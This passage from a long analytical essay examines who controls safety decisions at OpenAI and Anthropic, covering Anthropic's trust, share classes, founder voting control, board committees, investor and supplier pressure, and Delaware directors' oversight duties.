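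Kolter's testimony establishes that the committee has delayed some releases, at least twice by formal request, and all of those delays came before the attack. It is not publicly known whether the committee has ever blocked a release outright, and there is no public case of OpenAI releasing a model over its objection.

The agreement with California requires OpenAI to publish a report on its mission at least once a year, and the first was due around the end of October 2026. Not For Private Gain asked the company to explain in that report when the committee had used its powers, what staff it had and how it had learned of the July incident. OpenAI could also, without revealing trade secrets, publish the dates on which the committee received each major model's test results and finished its review, and whether it asked for a delay.

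## Anthropic's trust, board and founders

The Long-Term Benefit Trust, Anthropic's outside overseer, chooses most of the company's directors, who can give the chief executive orders or dismiss him. The trust has no general power to halt a release, unlike OpenAI's safety committee, which can halt one but does not choose the people who run the company. Anthropic's seven co-founders control most of the votes on other matters. When Anthropic listed its shares, Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, asked who gets to say no if the company's mission and its commercial interests collide; in a serious dispute, it might be the employees.

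### Five classes of share

Anthropic set up the trust in 2023. In an article for the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, the company's lawyers called it a "purpose trust", meaning that the trustees pursue a stated purpose instead of managing property for particular people. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* says the company designed the trust to keep its five trustees free of any financial interest in Anthropic. The trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors, so neither founders nor shareholders choose them.

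Anthropic divided its shares into five classes for its listing in November 2026. The table draws on Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* and on Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus.

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Share of profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders, staff | One per share, together 49.9% on general matters | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the founders | A few special matters | No |
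| F | Founder LLC, which holds the only share | 50.1% on general matters | No |
| N | Business partners such as Google and Amazon, and a charitable fund | None, with some legal exceptions | Yes |
| T | The trust, which holds the only share | Elects and removes a majority of directors | No |

Founder LLC holds 50.1% of the total votes, and that percentage does not shrink when Anthropic issues new shares. Each of the seven founders has one vote in the LLC, and the majority decides how the LLC votes. Four founders can therefore commit the full 50.1% over the objections of the other three. Each founder will own about 3.2% of the Class A shares after the listing, according to another Financial Express article, *Anthropic IPO*, so those four would own only about 13%. Each founder's own Class A shares also carry about 1.6% of the total votes, so all seven voting together would have about 61%.

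Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg can each outvote all their other shareholders, while Dario Amodei needs three of his co-founders to vote with him. He may get those votes easily, since his sister Daniela is president and the other five hold senior posts at the company he runs. A founder who quits can lose their place in Founder LLC, The Straits Times reported, so resigning in protest risks forfeiting their vote.

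The trust fills four of the seven board seats, and Founder LLC has no vote on them. The founders control the election of the other three directors, and the Amodeis hold two of those seats. Anthropic told investors that no public company offered a direct precedent, according to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights*.

Class E shares give employees votes in special cases. Mowshowitz found that the number of votes an employee gets depends almost entirely on how many shares they have pledged to charity. Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) relayed a report that these votes would break ties on some corporate issues. The most important of these issues seems to be the future of the trust.

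### When the founders' control ends

A founder can lose their place in Founder LLC by quitting, dying, selling too many shares or giving "cause" for removal. The Class F share starts to lose its power when fewer than three founders or successors to founders remain. According to Fortune's October account of the prospectus, the number has to stay below three for 90 days. Until then the share keeps its full 50.1%, so if only three members were left, two of them could direct it. Because successors count toward the three, founder control might also continue after some of the founders are gone.

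Class E expires along with Class F. The trust still elects most of the board, with no fixed end date, and ordinary shareholders elect the rest. According to KSL.com's version of *Who controls powerful AI?*, the board also becomes staggered, so only some seats come up for election each year. A hostile investor would then need more than one annual meeting to win every seat open to shareholders.

Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic once enough founders have left, but he thinks this will happen well after Anthropic expects AI to have transformed the world. If he is right, the trust will be weakest during the years when the company's safety decisions matter most.

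### If the trustees wanted a new chief executive

Suppose the trustees lose confidence in Dario Amodei. In TheWrap's *After OpenAI’s Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity*, published in late 2023, a company spokesperson said the trust "could not remove the CEO or President". The 2026 prospectus gives it no direct power to do so either. The trustees would have to work through the board:

1. The trustees agree among themselves. There were only three in August 2026, so if they decide by majority, two would be enough.
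2. They ask the directors they elected to dismiss Amodei, and replace any who refuse. The founders and shareholders have no vote on this.
3. The board votes. If the three directors outside the trust's control oppose the dismissal, all four of the trust's directors have to support it.
4. The board appoints a successor, and the staff accept that person or threaten to leave.

The third step is harder than it looks because all four of the trust's directors must vote for the dismissal. If each had a 90% chance of supporting it and decided independently, all four would do so only 66% of the time. The trustees could replace a director who held out, but they would have to find someone willing to join the board during the dispute. Mowshowitz also describes one of the four seats as "trickier" than the others, so that vote may be less secure.

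For much of 2026 the trust had no fourth director. In October, *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026), listed three directors elected by the trust, three elected by shareholders, and one vacancy. Under the charter then in force, the chief executive broke ties. On paper, Amodei could have broken a 3–3 tie on his own dismissal, although a court might have objected. The rule mattered more for ordinary business. With one seat empty, Amodei needed only two other directors to pass a motion, even if all three of the trust's directors voted against it.

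With a full board, Anthropic's directors would be in a stronger position than those at Meta, whom Zuckerberg can replace, or those at SpaceX, who cannot dismiss Musk. If four directors dismissed Amodei as chief executive, Anthropic's founders could keep him on the board, because they control three seats, but they could not vote out those four directors. To reinstate him, they would have to win over one of the four or overrule the trust.

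After OpenAI's crisis in 2023, investors and customers asked Brian Israel, then Anthropic's general counsel, whether the same thing could happen there. He told them it could not, according to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes*. But Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who had spoken to Anthropic while it was designing the trust, told TheWrap that she could imagine a similar episode, although the structure aimed at stability. Israel's answer was easier to defend at the time, when the trust elected only one of five directors. A trust that elects four of seven directors can set off the same kind of crisis, even though it cannot dismiss anyone itself.

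### If the founders wanted to end the trust

The founders cannot vote the trustees out. To take away the trust's powers against its will, they would have to overrule it, and Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as allowing this if the employees side with them:

1. At least four of the seven founders agree to use the Class F share against the trust.
2. Employees with enough Class E votes support them.
3. If the change means amending the company's charter, Delaware law ordinarily requires the board to propose it first. An override written into the trust's own agreement could avoid this step.

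On this reading, neither the trustees nor outside shareholders have a veto. The trustees' best defence would be the third step, where it applies, because they choose most of the directors who would have to propose the change.

Accounts from before the listing describe a different rule. When Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter, the Harvard scholars who compared OpenAI with Ben & Jerry's, were writing, an 85% majority of investors could end the trust, Fortune (2026) reported. The charter allowed Anthropic to convert the trust's share into an ordinary one only with the trust's consent. Finding no investor override there, loops concluded that the rule must be in the unpublished trust agreement.

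The founders would have found the old rule hard to use. *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* (Weinberg and Pau, 2026) reported that Dario Amodei owned roughly 2% of the company and that the seven founders had similar stakes, or about 14% together. If votes had followed ownership, the founders would have needed the support of holders of another 71%. Now they need the support of people who work for them. Investors can no longer end the trust over the founders' objections, so the new arrangement protects the trust from investors but leaves it more exposed to the founders.

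The extent of this added exposure depends on the employees. Those with the most Class E votes have pledged the most shares to charity, and they may care more about Anthropic's mission than its share price. They also have less of their own money at stake. If an employee has pledged half of a $10 million holding, a 50% fall in the price costs her $2.5 million instead of $5 million. But these employees chose to work for the founders, probably trust them and may depend on them for promotion.

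At OpenAI, employees could only threaten to leave. Anthropic's employees could do that too, but they could also lawfully help the founders overrule the trust. If the trust's directors dismissed Amodei, the founders could ask staff to help them replace the directors and bring him back. Trustees who foresaw this might never try to remove him. They would be more likely to succeed if employees already knew them and could see solid evidence for their complaint, which OpenAI's directors failed to provide.

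Anthropic defends founder control by calling its co-founders "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", according to The Straits Times. *What should I say publicly about accountability*, a business ethics professor's outline for a newspaper article, describes the trust as the best mechanism left for holding founders to their stated mission, but warns that founder control could in effect surpass it. Fried had the opposite worry about Ben & Jerry's, whose independent directors were hard to remove. An override addresses that worry by providing a way to stop reckless trustees, but it also lets the founders remove careful trustees who get in their way, provided the staff agree.

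### The Amodeis and the board's committees

Dario Amodei is both chief executive and a director. Daniela Amodei helps him run the company as president and also chairs the board that supervises him. She sits on the nominating committee, which looks for new directors. As a controlled company, Anthropic is exempt from a rule that would require every member of that committee to be an independent director. The rule has much the same aim as the trust, which is meant to strengthen outside oversight. But Anthropic counts as a controlled company because the trust can elect a majority of the board, according to UA.News.

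The exemption matters little if the trustees find their own candidates, but if they rely on the committee to suggest names, Daniela Amodei could influence the choice of directors who are supposed to be independent of her and her brother.

Other parts of the board are more conventional. Only independent directors sit on the audit and compensation committees, and Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, is the lead independent director. A lead independent director usually chairs meetings of the outside directors without management present, where they can discuss the Amodeis frankly.

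The safety and risk committee has two members, Vas Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, both elected by the trust. Narasimhan's work at Novartis prepared him in one respect, because a drug company must satisfy a regulator before it can sell a new medicine, but he also has that company to run. Liddell was chief financial officer of Microsoft and then of General Motors, so he knows how large companies control risk, but he is not an AI researcher. With only two members, the committee cannot outvote the other directors, and if the two disagree, it has no majority view to give the board.

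Executives decide on releases under the Responsible Scaling Policy, so a committee with doubts about a launch would have to persuade them or get the full board to overrule them.

The trustees own no Anthropic shares, but the directors they choose do. Narasimhan has 176,050 shares, most of them through a company he controls. Liddell and Hastings each have 9,410 in stock awards. Before the listing, Liddell and his wife expressed interest in buying up to $3 million more, and a donor-advised fund (an account for charitable giving) that Hastings set up was considering buying up to $300 million. Such shareholdings are normal and give directors a reason to pay attention. But directors who hold shares could lose money by voting to delay a model, unlike the independent directors who dismissed Sam Altman.

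### What the trustees hear

The trust's share entitles it to advance notice of certain board actions that could materially affect Anthropic's business or organisation. The notice is of limited use for safety because a launch that needs no board vote might never trigger it. The trustees also receive their copies of Risk Reports after the decision.

The trustees also learn things informally. Weinberg and Pau reported that trustees often attend board meetings, where they meet both Amodeis, and that they advise on policy and safety. By Adams and Ferreira's reasoning, executives might be fairly open with advisers who cannot overrule them. But the trustees can remove most of the directors, so executives who feared for their jobs would still have reason to be guarded.

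The trustees reportedly encouraged Anthropic to limit the release of Mythos Preview, a model with unusually strong hacking skills, and the company gave access only to selected users. This shows that trustees discuss particular models with management, as well as board appointments. But it is weak evidence of how much power they have, because the executives may have wanted a limited release anyway. A better test would be a model that the executives wanted to sell widely and the trustees wanted to hold back.

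Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a Swiss version of a Wall Street Journal article, went further and said the trust could stop company decisions. That is true in at least one situation. If Anthropic justifies a release largely by citing the risks of rivals' models, both the board and the trust must approve the Risk Report. For most other decisions, the trustees can ask questions, give advice or change the directors.

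### Empty seats and unpublished terms

The trust has been slow to use its main power. Under the original plan, it would begin with one of five directors and gain a second and then a third as time passed or Anthropic raised more money. It did not get a majority until April 14, 2026, when Narasimhan joined the board, and less than six weeks later Jay Kreps, another of its directors, stepped down. In August, Kingston, a business ethics professor, found no timetable for replacing Kreps. The seat was still vacant in October, and Financial Express's list of the directors in the final prospectus includes no new name, so the trust appears to have had three of the six directors on the day Anthropic's shares began trading.

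Anthropic can fairly say that it had promised the trust a majority only by 2027, so April 2026 was early, but that does not explain why the seat stayed empty for about six months. The trustees could fill it without the consent of a founder or investor. They may have been looking for an exceptional candidate, but meanwhile they lacked the majority that gives the trust its force.

Outsiders could not be sure which directors the trust had chosen. When Anthropic announced in February that Liddell had joined the board, it did not say who had appointed him. Kingston first inferred that the trust had, then decided that the company was more likely counting Daniela Amodei towards the trust's majority. In a later account of the charter, loops lists Liddell as one of the trust's directors and Daniela Amodei as a director elected by ordinary shareholders.

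Critics have complained for years that Anthropic has kept the trust agreement private. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argued that stockholders could apparently overrule or abolish the trust, and that the company had never shown that the trust could do anything stockholders disliked. Anthropic has sometimes called the trust an experiment, which is a reason to keep some way of changing it, but people can judge an experiment only if they know its terms. The prospectus settled part of the dispute by disclosing much more about the trust's powers and confirming that other people can overrule the trust.

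The lawyers who described the trust in 2023 mentioned that the company and some long-standing stockholders could enforce the agreement, which sounded as if investors could give the trustees orders. That suspicion now looks weaker. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* later reported an independent adviser's unverified claim that this was ordinary Delaware practice and would matter only if the trust broke its own rules. The explanation is plausible because a purpose trust has no beneficiaries who could take a negligent trustee to court, so somebody else needs the right to do it.

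The trustees' expertise is a separate concern. Paul Christiano, who now sits on OpenAI's safety committee, was an early member of the trust. By August 2026 the three remaining trustees were Neil Buddy Shah, who comes from global health, Richard Fontaine, a national security expert, and Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve. Kingston thought the trustees could speak to foreign policy and economic disruption, but that concern about losing control of AI was less well represented. He also noted that Bernanke had endorsed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book about that danger. Mowshowitz similarly sees the trust as a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

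Anthropic says its trustees come from fields that include AI safety. It could also argue that trustees mainly need to be good at choosing directors and do not have to evaluate models themselves. But if neither the trustees nor the safety committee's members are specialists, they will struggle to tell when an executive's technical argument is weak. The trust can ask for an outside review of a Risk Report, which would help if the trustees know when to ask for one.

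The trustees' independence also has limits. Anthropic pays them hundreds of thousands of dollars a year, according to Weinberg and Pau. In August, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the California Supreme Court, left the trust to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer. There is no sign that he had been lenient in the hope of a job, but a trustee who knows such a move is possible has a reason to stay on good terms with the executives. A waiting period between the two roles would remove much of that incentive.

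### The delay in November

Sarah Kreps, a professor at Cornell University, said in Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* that the real test of the company's promises would come when public benefit became costly. On November 30, less than two weeks after the listing, Dario Amodei wrote in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, that Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge body of data. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. It was at least inconvenient, although the company continued its smaller-scale research.

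Management appears to have made the decision. Amodei announced it, and he and the Responsible Scaling Officer already had the authority to hold back a training run. It went further than Mowshowitz had expected. He had concluded from the prospectus that Anthropic would not slow down unless the rest of the industry did too. The delay may have little practical effect. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated in December that it would postpone dangerous AI capabilities by a median of two to three days.

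The trust could not have ordered this delay, but it could have asked the executives for one and, if they refused, asked the directors to intervene. The board had the legal power to postpone the run without dismissing anyone. But if the trust's fourth board seat was still empty, the trust's three directors would have needed one more vote to postpone the run, from Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei or Yasmin Razavi, a partner at Spark Capital, whose funds own Anthropic shares.

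The trustees could have broken the deadlock by electing a fourth director, but only if they had a candidate ready. They had already spent about six months on that seat, and a training run can start in a day. Public shareholders could not have forced a delay either, because the founders outvote them and shareholders do not normally decide when a company trains its models. In the same essay, Amodei proposed a law that would let the government block risky training runs, which Anthropic's own trust cannot do.

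## How investors change the relationship

Anthropic's public shareholders could not have ordered or forbidden the training delay that Dario Amodei announced in November. They could sell their shares, which would make the next delay more expensive for everyone at the company who owns some. Most investors in AI companies can likewise rarely give a board orders, but they affect how much a cautious decision costs.

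### Votes, seats, contracts and money

Votes are an investor's most direct tool, but they have little effect at OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Fried and Reiter's *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (2026), OpenAI's charter lets holders of two-thirds of the voting power outside the Foundation remove up to a third of the directors in any 12 months. The Foundation can then appoint whoever it likes to replace them. Anthropic warned buyers of its listed shares that they could not change the outcome of a vote "regardless of how they vote", according to Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live*.

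A board seat gives an investor information and a voice, and sometimes a veto. Before Anthropic's listing, its charter allowed an agreement with investors to require that certain decisions have the approval of either a director elected by some of the investors or 61% of the board. The trust's four directors make up 57% of the seven-member board, so they could not have passed such a decision alone. Anthropic has not published the agreement, so outsiders do not know which decisions it covered.

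Investors can also attach conditions to their money. Amazon has committed up to $33 billion to Anthropic, and some of that depends on milestones, according to Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*, a page on an investment site. If a milestone is a revenue target, executives have a reason to hurry even if Amazon never mentions safety.

The next funding round matters most to a company that is short of cash. In 2024 TIME noted that Anthropic had raised $7 billion in a year, mostly from Amazon and Google, and would need more. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* reports that by June 2026 the company had raised $141 billion and held about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments. It could now operate for a long time even if investors refused to put in more money.

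Lawsuits give investors little power over safety decisions. Fried and Reiter point out that a Delaware court will accept how a public benefit corporation's directors balance profit and mission if they were informed, had no personal stake and made a decision that a sensible person could approve. An investor who sued because a safety delay cost money would probably lose.

### Backers who also supply the computers

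Microsoft owns 27% of OpenAI but appoints none of its directors. The State of AI reported in June 2026 that Google owns about 14% of Anthropic, and Google and Amazon both hold non-voting shares in the company. These investors have more influence as suppliers than as shareholders. Altman once told an interviewer that OpenAI's work would more or less stop if Microsoft cut off its access to servers, according to *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 chapter in the Harvard Law Review.

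Anthropic buys computing capacity from several suppliers, which has reduced its dependence on any one of them. It has agreed to spend $111 billion with Google, $110 billion with Amazon and $31 billion with Microsoft, whether or not it uses the capacity. It has also agreed to pay SpaceX up to $120.5 billion over terms that run into 2029, or about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is available, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. Elon Musk therefore controls both a competitor of Anthropic and one of its largest suppliers.

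These contracts put pressure on Anthropic even if no supplier ever contacts the company. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, or $5.6 billion a month, and the full SpaceX bill alone would take more than half of each month's revenue. If Anthropic set aside a third of the SpaceX computers for a new model and then postponed the launch by two months, it would pay about $2 billion for machines that were idle or doing less valuable work. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reported the company's warning that its revenue depends mostly on usage while many of its computing costs are fixed, so slow growth could leave it short of cash.

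Anthropic's suppliers may not want it to hurry. Google and Amazon are shareholders and gain when Anthropic grows, but they and Microsoft also sell competing models, so they might welcome a delay to one of its launches. Anthropic warned that they might favour their own models in pricing, placement or access to computing power.

### The argument that profit wins in the end

The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales introduced the term "amoral drift" to describe how a company gradually loses its social commitments under market pressure. Suppose a company's shares are worth $100 if it avoids polluting, and a bidder who plans to pollute offers $110. A shareholder with one vote in a million may prefer clean rivers, but her decision will almost certainly not affect the outcome, so she might as well take the extra $10. If enough shareholders reason this way, the bidder wins, so a board that expects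 such a bid will pollute first to avoid being replaced.

OpenAI and Anthropic have blocked this route by limiting what shareholders can do. Anthropic told investors that its structure would make an unwanted takeover harder, according to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights through Founder LLC*. The Harvard chapter argues that both companies guarded against the wrong people. It calls employees and suppliers with large stakes in future profits "superstakeholders". Ordinary shareholders can only sell, but superstakeholders can also withdraw skilled labour or computing power. In 2023 OpenAI's staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, which had offered them jobs.

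Owning shares also changes how much risk an employee wants the company to take. If a plan has an even chance of tripling the company's value or destroying it, an employee who has only a salary would rather avoid it, because she gains little from success and may lose her job. A colleague with $1 million in shares may favour the plan, because it would make them worth $1.5 million on average.

Even a charity can have a reason to seek profit. Fried and Reiter note that part of the value OpenAI creates goes to its Foundation, whose directors choose which causes to fund. The Foundation's stake is worth nearly $200 billion, so a 10% fall in its value would cost the Foundation about $20 billion, twenty times the minimum it planned to spend in a year. A director could sincerely believe that $20 billion of medical research would do more good than a three-month delay.

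Events since the chapter appeared give it some support. OpenAI's 2025 reorganisation removed the cap on investors' profits and dropped the word "safely" from the company's mission. Fried told Gioino (2026), in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*, that the missing word matters little because the attorneys general still require the Foundation to attend to safety. In February 2026, Anthropic gave up its promise to pause. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, accuses Anthropic's leaders of giving early staff and investors the impression that the company would not advance AI capabilities, and then releasing models that did.

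Other events suggest the opposite. The nonprofit kept control of OpenAI, though two attorneys general had to intervene to secure that. In late September 2026, OpenAI held back a new model that had done poorly in safety tests, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (2026). Anthropic postponed a training run less than two weeks after its listing, when a company is normally most anxious to please new shareholders.

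It is hard to say how much of the drift comes from investors. Anthropic gave competition as a reason for dropping its promise, and a charity with the same rivals would have faced the same problem. But Anthropic also had to keep up with those rivals to attract money, so the pressures from competitors and investors overlap. The cautious decisions so far have led to short delays and fairly small losses. A long delay while competitors released better models would be much stronger evidence against the chapter's suggestion that drift may be inevitable.

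### Ben & Jerry's, Hershey and Novo Nordisk

Fried and Reiter worry that boards may do too much for their mission as well as too little. They use the term "self-appointed mission guardians" for people whom investors did not choose but who can override investors for the sake of a mission. They found only three companies where guardians had a mission sharply at odds with profit: Ben & Jerry's, OpenAI and Anthropic.

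At Ben & Jerry's, the guardians' attempt to end sales in Israeli-controlled territories hurt its owner, Unilever, and left the local licensee with permanent rights to sell the ice cream. Unilever lost almost $10 billion in market value very quickly, according to *AI corporate governance and Ben & Jerry's risk*, Altiorem's summary of the paper. Gioino put the fall at $20 billion to $26 billion over several months. The board probably did not cause the whole fall, because American states sold less than $1 billion of Unilever investments and a large company's share price moves for many reasons.

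*Social Mission Impossible* (2024), in the Washington University Law Review, draws nearly the opposite lesson from Ben & Jerry's. It blames an arrangement that exposed a subsidiary with a social mission to a parent company that nobody could restrain. Both readings fit the facts, because the guardians had enough power to start a dispute, but Unilever could end it through its control of the company's operations and finances.

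Fried and Reiter think investors should not take comfort from Hershey, the chocolate maker, and Novo Nordisk, the Danish drug company, which charitable bodies control without such fights. Hershey's profits support a school, and Novo Nordisk's pay for medical research and other good causes, so the people in charge of both charities want roughly what investors want, which is a profitable company.

| Company | Who chooses most or all directors | What they are meant to pursue | Can investors end the arrangement? |
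|---|---|---|---|
| Ben & Jerry's under Unilever | The independent directors themselves | A social mission and the brand's integrity | No |
| Hershey | A charitable trust with about 80% of the votes | Income for a school | No |
| Novo Nordisk | A foundation | A stable business and money for research | No |
| OpenAI | A nonprofit foundation | AI that benefits humanity | No |
| Anthropic before its listing | A trust | A balance of mission, profit and other interests | Yes, by a large majority |

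The comparison should not reassure the public either. Hershey and Novo Nordisk show that a charity can control a large, profitable company, but they don't show that the charity would give up much profit to prevent harm to outsiders.

### An exit for investors

Fried and Reiter preferred Anthropic's original arrangement, under which a large majority of stockholders could end the trust, a power they call a "kill switch". Trustees who know that investors can dismiss them will avoid unreasonable demands, so investors might never need to use the switch. The trust's designers made the required majority rise over time because they thought the company would need firmer commitments as its technology became more powerful.

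The case against letting investors end the trust is that it removes the protection when it is most needed. Suppose ending the trust would cost investors $20 billion in legal trouble, bad publicity and lost customers. They would accept a delay that cost them $5 billion, but would end the trust over one that cost $50 billion. The most capable models are likely to be the most profitable and the most dangerous, so the trustees would have the least power over the models they worried about most.

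Fried and Reiter reply that investors would be unlikely to use the switch if humanity were in danger, and might also fear public anger or government action. That may be true when the danger is obvious. But in the earlier example, shareholders would accept a 15% risk of serious failure when the ideal limit was 5%. If the trustees stopped a model with a 10% risk, those shareholders could sincerely think the trustees were being unreasonable and vote them out. Fried and Reiter accept that the switch makes guardians less able to carry out their mission.

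Fried and Reiter's paper came out in May 2026, before Anthropic's listing apparently moved control of the switch from investors to the founders and employees. That change gives investors less protection than Fried and Reiter wanted. It may not give the trust much more protection, since the founders and employees also own shares.

Fried and Reiter also doubt that guardians at one or two companies can do much for the public, because competitors would take up any profitable project that the guardians refused. Few founders seem eager to copy the idea. Ilya Sutskever and Mira Murati both started companies after leaving OpenAI, and neither company has guardians, according to Gioino.

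### What a listing adds

A listed company must publish audited accounts and tell investors about serious risks. Anthropic devoted 93 of the 335 pages in its October filing to risks, while SpaceX used 38 of more than 250, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. Auditors check the accounts but not the safety tests. The required disclosures cover what matters to investors, which may leave out a danger that falls entirely on other people. Mowshowitz thought Anthropic's filing played down both the danger and the company's willingness to pay for safety.

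Investors can sue if a prospectus contains a false or misleading statement about something important. Under American law, directors can also be personally liable unless they show that they checked the facts with reasonable care. This gives them a selfish reason to question what executives tell them about safety, at least before the company publishes it.

Anthropic warned that its decisions might conflict with investors' financial interests and that its public purpose might lead it to delay or abandon opportunities, NDTV Profit reported. The warning protects Anthropic because shareholders can hardly claim that a safety delay surprised them, but it does not commit the company to delaying anything.

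Investors can pay less for shares in a company that is free to put its mission ahead of profit. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that some investors might value the shares less because Anthropic must balance profit with its mission. Morningstar's *Anthropic's IPO will be huge—and risky* told investors to watch whether stronger safeguards could slow product releases or limit what Anthropic earns from its best models. Executives and staff at a publicly traded company can see within minutes how investors react to a delay, while those at a private company usually have to wait until the next funding round.

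Controlled-company status exempts a listed company from the usual requirements for independent directors, but the company must still publish its accounts and is liable for misleading statements. Shareholders in Anthropic or SpaceX can therefore learn a lot about a decision they dislike, but they can do little about it except sell their shares.

OpenAI has not gone public yet. It filed confidentially for a listing in June 2026, but in September Altman signalled that it would not go ahead while safety risks were mounting, the Los Angeles Times reported. This is a sensible reason, since a company that expects to slow down may not want its share price to fall at the same time. OpenAI may also have had other reasons. Fried had predicted in June that the company's structure might make it hard to get a good price, and that it might then ask the attorneys general to change their agreement. Staying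 private also spares OpenAI from explaining the summer's break-in to investors in a public prospectus.

### Shares, bonuses and shareholder proposals

Each of Anthropic's seven founders holds between 241 million and 245 million shares, according to Financial Express. A $10 rise in the share price is worth about $2.4 billion to each founder. They have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which would leave each with about $500 million of that gain. The pledge makes greed a less likely motive, but a founder who expects the donations to do a lot of good still has reason to want a high share price.

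Employees have also done well from rapid growth. In May 2025, Anthropic let staff who had been there for at least two years sell up to 20% of their shares, to a maximum of $2 million per person, at a price that valued the company at $61.5 billion (The Decoder's *Some Anthropic staffers are poised to become millionaires this month*). A later funding round valued it at $965 billion. An employee who kept $8 million of shares in 2025 would have had about $125 million by then, ignoring dilution from new shares.

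A company could also try to reward caution. The Harvard chapter suggests giving staff more shares after about three years if the company meets its safety goals, and fewer if it has accidents. The amount tied to safety might have to be large. If an engineer has $1 million in shares and only a tenth of them depend on safety, she loses $100,000 if the company misses its goals but gains $1 million if the share price doubles.

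Someone also has to measure safety, and a board that has come to favour profit could set easy goals. The chapter therefore argues for an outside assessor such as Anthropic's trust. Some harms might appear only years after the shares had been paid out, and few recruits would agree to wait that long for their shares. There is no well-known case of a leading AI company tying pay to the safety of its models. Microsoft came fairly close in 2024, when it said that part of its senior executives' pay would depend on cybersecurity.

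The chapter also describes loans that reward a company for keeping to its mission. One kind is forgiven if the borrower meets its social goals. Another is cheap debt that converts into shares if the founders abandon the mission, which dilutes everyone else's holding. A company could use the money to pay staff in cash instead of shares. But it would have to find lenders willing to lose money for a good cause, and AI companies need enormous sums.

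Shareholders can ask for more oversight by putting a proposal to the annual meeting, as activists did at Meta. Such proposals have not won much support at the big technology companies that back AI developers. A proposal for a report on AI-generated misinformation received roughly a fifth of the votes at Microsoft in December 2023, and a similar one received a slightly smaller share at Alphabet in 2024. A proposal for a new board committee on AI received about a tenth of the votes at Amazon that year.

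Larry Page and Sergey Brin hold about half of Alphabet's votes, so the proposal there probably won about a third of the votes held by other shareholders. No founder has a majority at Amazon or Microsoft, where the proposals failed because most of the other shareholders also opposed them. The Standard reported that the Anthropic founders' 50.1% of the vote also applies to shareholder proposals. A proposal they opposed would therefore fail even if every other shareholder voted for it.

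## What company law and regulators require

Even if the founders control the vote, other shareholders can sue the directors, and a state attorney general can sue the company. Both usually act after something has gone wrong. But directors who know what evidence a court might later ask to see have a reason to request it themselves, so the law can affect how a board delegates even if nobody sues.

### What a Delaware board may hand over

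OpenAI Group, Anthropic and Alphabet are Delaware corporations. Under section 141 of the state's company law (*Directors and Officers*, Delaware Code), the board manages the business or directs the people who do. Directors can therefore leave daily decisions, including releases, to the chief executive. A company's charter can also transfer some of the board's powers to other people, for example by requiring an outside body to approve each launch.

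The board can give nearly all its powers to a committee, which may consist of a single director. The main exceptions are changes to the bylaws and matters that need a shareholder vote. A board could therefore authorise one director to halt any training run. Only directors can sit on such a committee, whereas OpenAI's first safety committee also included employees. The company's charter can give some directors extra votes on particular matters. For example, the chair of a safety committee could have three votes on whether to train a model.

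Section 141(e) fully protects directors who rely in good faith on reports from the company's officers, employees and committees, or from experts whom the company chose with reasonable care. If a safety team wrongly reports that a model is harmless, directors who honestly believed the report have a strong defence. But a director who suspects the person reporting is hiding something can hardly claim to rely on the report in good faith. OpenAI's directors were in that position in 2023 and needed another source of information.

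Under the business judgment rule, Delaware courts defer to directors who act loyally and carefully (State of Delaware, *The Delaware Way*). A board that studied a model's risks, had no conflict of interest and approved the release would probably win in court even if the release went badly. The rule does not protect a board that never considered the risks, because that board made no judgement about them.

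### The duty of oversight

Directors have a duty of oversight that comes from a 1996 decision about Caremark, a healthcare company that had paid about $250 million after a federal investigation into payments connected with patient referrals. The judge, William Allen, wrote that directors must try in good faith to set up a system that brings serious legal problems to their attention. They do not have to spy on their employees. Directors breach the duty if they set up no reporting system or deliberately ignore the warnings from one they have.

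Shareholders almost never won such cases until the Delaware Supreme Court's *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), which concerned the ice cream maker Blue Bell. A listeria outbreak in its products killed three people in 2015. Managers had received positive tests for the bacteria well before the outbreak, but board minutes contained no record of anyone telling the directors.

Blue Bell's board had no food safety committee, no regular process for managers to report on food safety, and no schedule for discussing it, according to a summary on JD Supra, a legal news site. The company had nominally complied with federal food safety rules, but the court held that this did not show that the board itself was monitoring safety. The court still called the test a tough one for shareholders but said a board must at least try to monitor safety, according to the law firm Norton Rose Fulbright.

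Boeing's directors faced a similar claim after two crashes of its 737 MAX aircraft killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019. In 2021 a Delaware court let the case go ahead. No committee of Boeing's board had specific responsibility for aircraft safety, and shareholders alleged that the board had focused too much on rapid production. The directors settled for $237.5 million, as JD Supra reported, and the insurers paid. The money went to Boeing, and the passengers' families had to bring their own claims.

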